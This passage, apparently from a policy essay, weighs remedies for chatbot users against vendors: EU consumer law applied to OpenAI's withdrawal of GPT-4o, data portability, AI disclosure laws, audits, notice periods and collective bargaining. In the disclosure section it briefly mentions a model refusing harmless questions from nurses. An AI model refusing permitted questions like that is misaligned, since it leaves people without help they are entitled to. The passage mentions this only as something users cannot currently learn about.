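| Data portability and interoperability | Exploitation, and domination of dependent users | Leaks when data moves, and standards that may hold back new features |
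| Public disclosure | Exploitation of users' ignorance | Staff time, and some help to rivals and attackers |
| Independent audits | Domination | Auditors' fees, and more people who could leak secrets |
| Minimum notice periods | Domination | Computers that serve a shrinking number of users |
| Collective bargaining | Exploitation and domination | Organisers' time, and activists who may not speak for most users |

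None of these measures is designed to fix an unfair split of the value between vendors and users. Consumers don't currently need such a fix, and if vendors later kept most of the value, taxing their profits would address that more directly.

### A withdrawn model under European law

The European Union's Digital Content Directive already limits how vendors may change a consumer digital service. Under Article 19, a vendor may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service up to standard only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, and the vendor explains them clearly and makes them at no extra cost to the consumer.

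If the change harms a consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the vendor also has to tell her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later, and get back what she paid for the remaining time. She doesn't have this right to cancel if the vendor lets her keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

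A subscriber in Lyon, for example, might have relied on GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A court would probably treat the withdrawal as a change to the service, because ChatGPT itself continued. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on more popular models, which might be a valid reason for the change, since the directive's preamble accepts "important operational reasons". The notice looks more doubtful, because campaigners say that OpenAI posted it on its website without contacting users directly, and a web page that the company can edit is probably not something a consumer can keep.

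She would also have to show that the harm was more than minor. The preamble makes this an objective test, based on the service's purpose and the quality normal for its type. If newer models do better at most tasks, a court might call her loss minor, however much she misses the old one. If she won with half of a €20 month left, she would get about €10 and the right to cancel, though she could have cancelled anyway. Article 19 is worth more to someone who has paid for a year.

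*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Article 19 offers the subscriber in Lyon a little compensation, but it doesn't give her the model back or any say in the next model retirement, so it leaves OpenAI's power over her almost unchanged.

Some GPT-4o users want more than that. Their *EU/EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* gives Plus and Pro subscribers in 29 countries a letter demanding either access to GPT-4o or a partial refund for the time since its removal. If OpenAI's answer doesn't satisfy them, they can take the complaint to a European Consumer Centre. Article 19 doesn't itself give them a right to the old model. They would have a better case if OpenAI had broken the conditions for making a change and ChatGPT had fallen below the required standard, because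 consumers can then ask the vendor to fix the service.

Other parts of the directive address what users don't know. A vendor's public statements, including its advertising, help determine what quality consumers may expect, so Sam Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" might count against OpenAI. A consumer has to produce evidence of a fault, but the vendor must then prove that a continuing service was up to standard during the contract. This helps consumers, though the programmer who needed 690 tasks with each version would still need them to produce the evidence.

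The directive also covers free users if the vendor uses their personal data for more than running the service and obeying the law, though these users have no payments to recover. It does not protect people who use a chatbot for their business.

New subscribers can leave more easily. In July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a streaming offer whose content keeps changing is a digital service, so customers can withdraw within 14 days (Inside Privacy's *Digital Services*). Chatbots change at least as much, so the 14-day withdrawal period already in OpenAI's European terms is probably a legal right. Users can discover a bad product in two weeks, but they usually take longer to become dependent on a chatbot.

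### Taking data to a rival

European users can demand a copy of the personal data they have given a vendor and take it elsewhere. After cancelling, they can also retrieve other material they created, free and in a machine-readable format. The vendor does not have to return material that is useful only within its service, which might include instructions written around one model's quirks.

A copy helps only if another vendor's product can use it. Interoperability would mean, for example, a common format for a chatbot's memory of its user. Suppose that such a format cut the accounting firm's switching cost from $600 to $240. The highest price its present vendor could charge would fall from $105 a month to:

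$80 + $240 / 24 = $90

Telephone numbers provide some evidence that portability works. From 1993, American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies, and the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices in response. Unlike a phone number, which works identically on any network, a prompt may not work equally well on another model. Portability would also do little for someone attached to the model itself.

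### What disclosure laws tell an ordinary user

The EU's AI Act requires vendors to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data. They must give more detailed documents to regulators who request them and to companies that build on their models, but they do not have to publish them.

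California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly address severe risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Both laws require large developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

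Ordinary users learn a little from SB 53, which requires developers to publish a new frontier model's release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. But neither state law requires a vendor to tell subscribers when it lowers the default amount of reasoning, or how often its model refuses harmless questions from nurses. Both laws were written to prevent disasters, so users who want to know about everyday quality need a different law, perhaps one that requires a dated public list of changes.

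Evidence on disclosure in other fields is mixed. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after Los Angeles began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, inspection scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. The grades may have done less than people thought, even though they are far easier to read than a safety framework.

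### Auditors, notice and users who act together

Auditors could check facts that vendors won't publish, such as whether a chatbot runs the version its vendor tested. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, though it too addresses severe risks.

The reliability of an audit depends a lot on who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors check some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less. An auditor hired by an AI vendor would have the same reason to please its client as the auditors the factories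 chose.

Requiring minimum notice is probably the least burdensome way to limit a vendor's power to retire models. If 0.1 percent of users still choose an old model, keeping it for 90 days instead of 15 should take only a small share of the vendor's computers, although a rarely used model wastes some capacity. The rule would need an exception for models that prove dangerous. Wu cites a recommendation from research on web APIs to mark a feature as outdated and suggest alternatives before removing it.

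Nobody seems to have measured how much a longer notice period helps chatbot users. It should help people who need to move their work. Wu also describes a study of the closure of Soulmate AI, a companion app, in which some users saw the loss as a technical matter and others as a death. Longer notice gives the second group time to say goodbye, but it doesn't replace what they lose.

Collective bargaining comes closest to giving users power of their own. Lazar distinguishes a group, such as a company, which has rules for making decisions, from an aggregate, such as Facebook's users, which has none. Chatbot users are an aggregate too. An organisation that could move a million subscribers to a rival would turn those subscribers into a group that a vendor would have to listen to.

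Something similar has worked for household energy. In 2018 the British regulator Ofgem tested a scheme in which a company negotiated one deal on behalf of customers who had not switched for years. About 22 percent of those who received the offer switched supplier, compared with less than 3 percent of those who did not receive it. Those who switched saved an average of around £300 a year. Energy is much easier to bargain over than AI, because electricity from any supplier works the same way.

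Bargaining suits prices, notice periods and data better than it suits safety rules. Users who negotiated for fewer refusals would benefit, but if a hacker used the model to break into a clinic's booking system, the clinic would be harmed without having had a say in the negotiations. A fair answer to Lazar's "who" question therefore has to include people who don't use the product, and legislatures are better placed to represent them than a union of subscribers.
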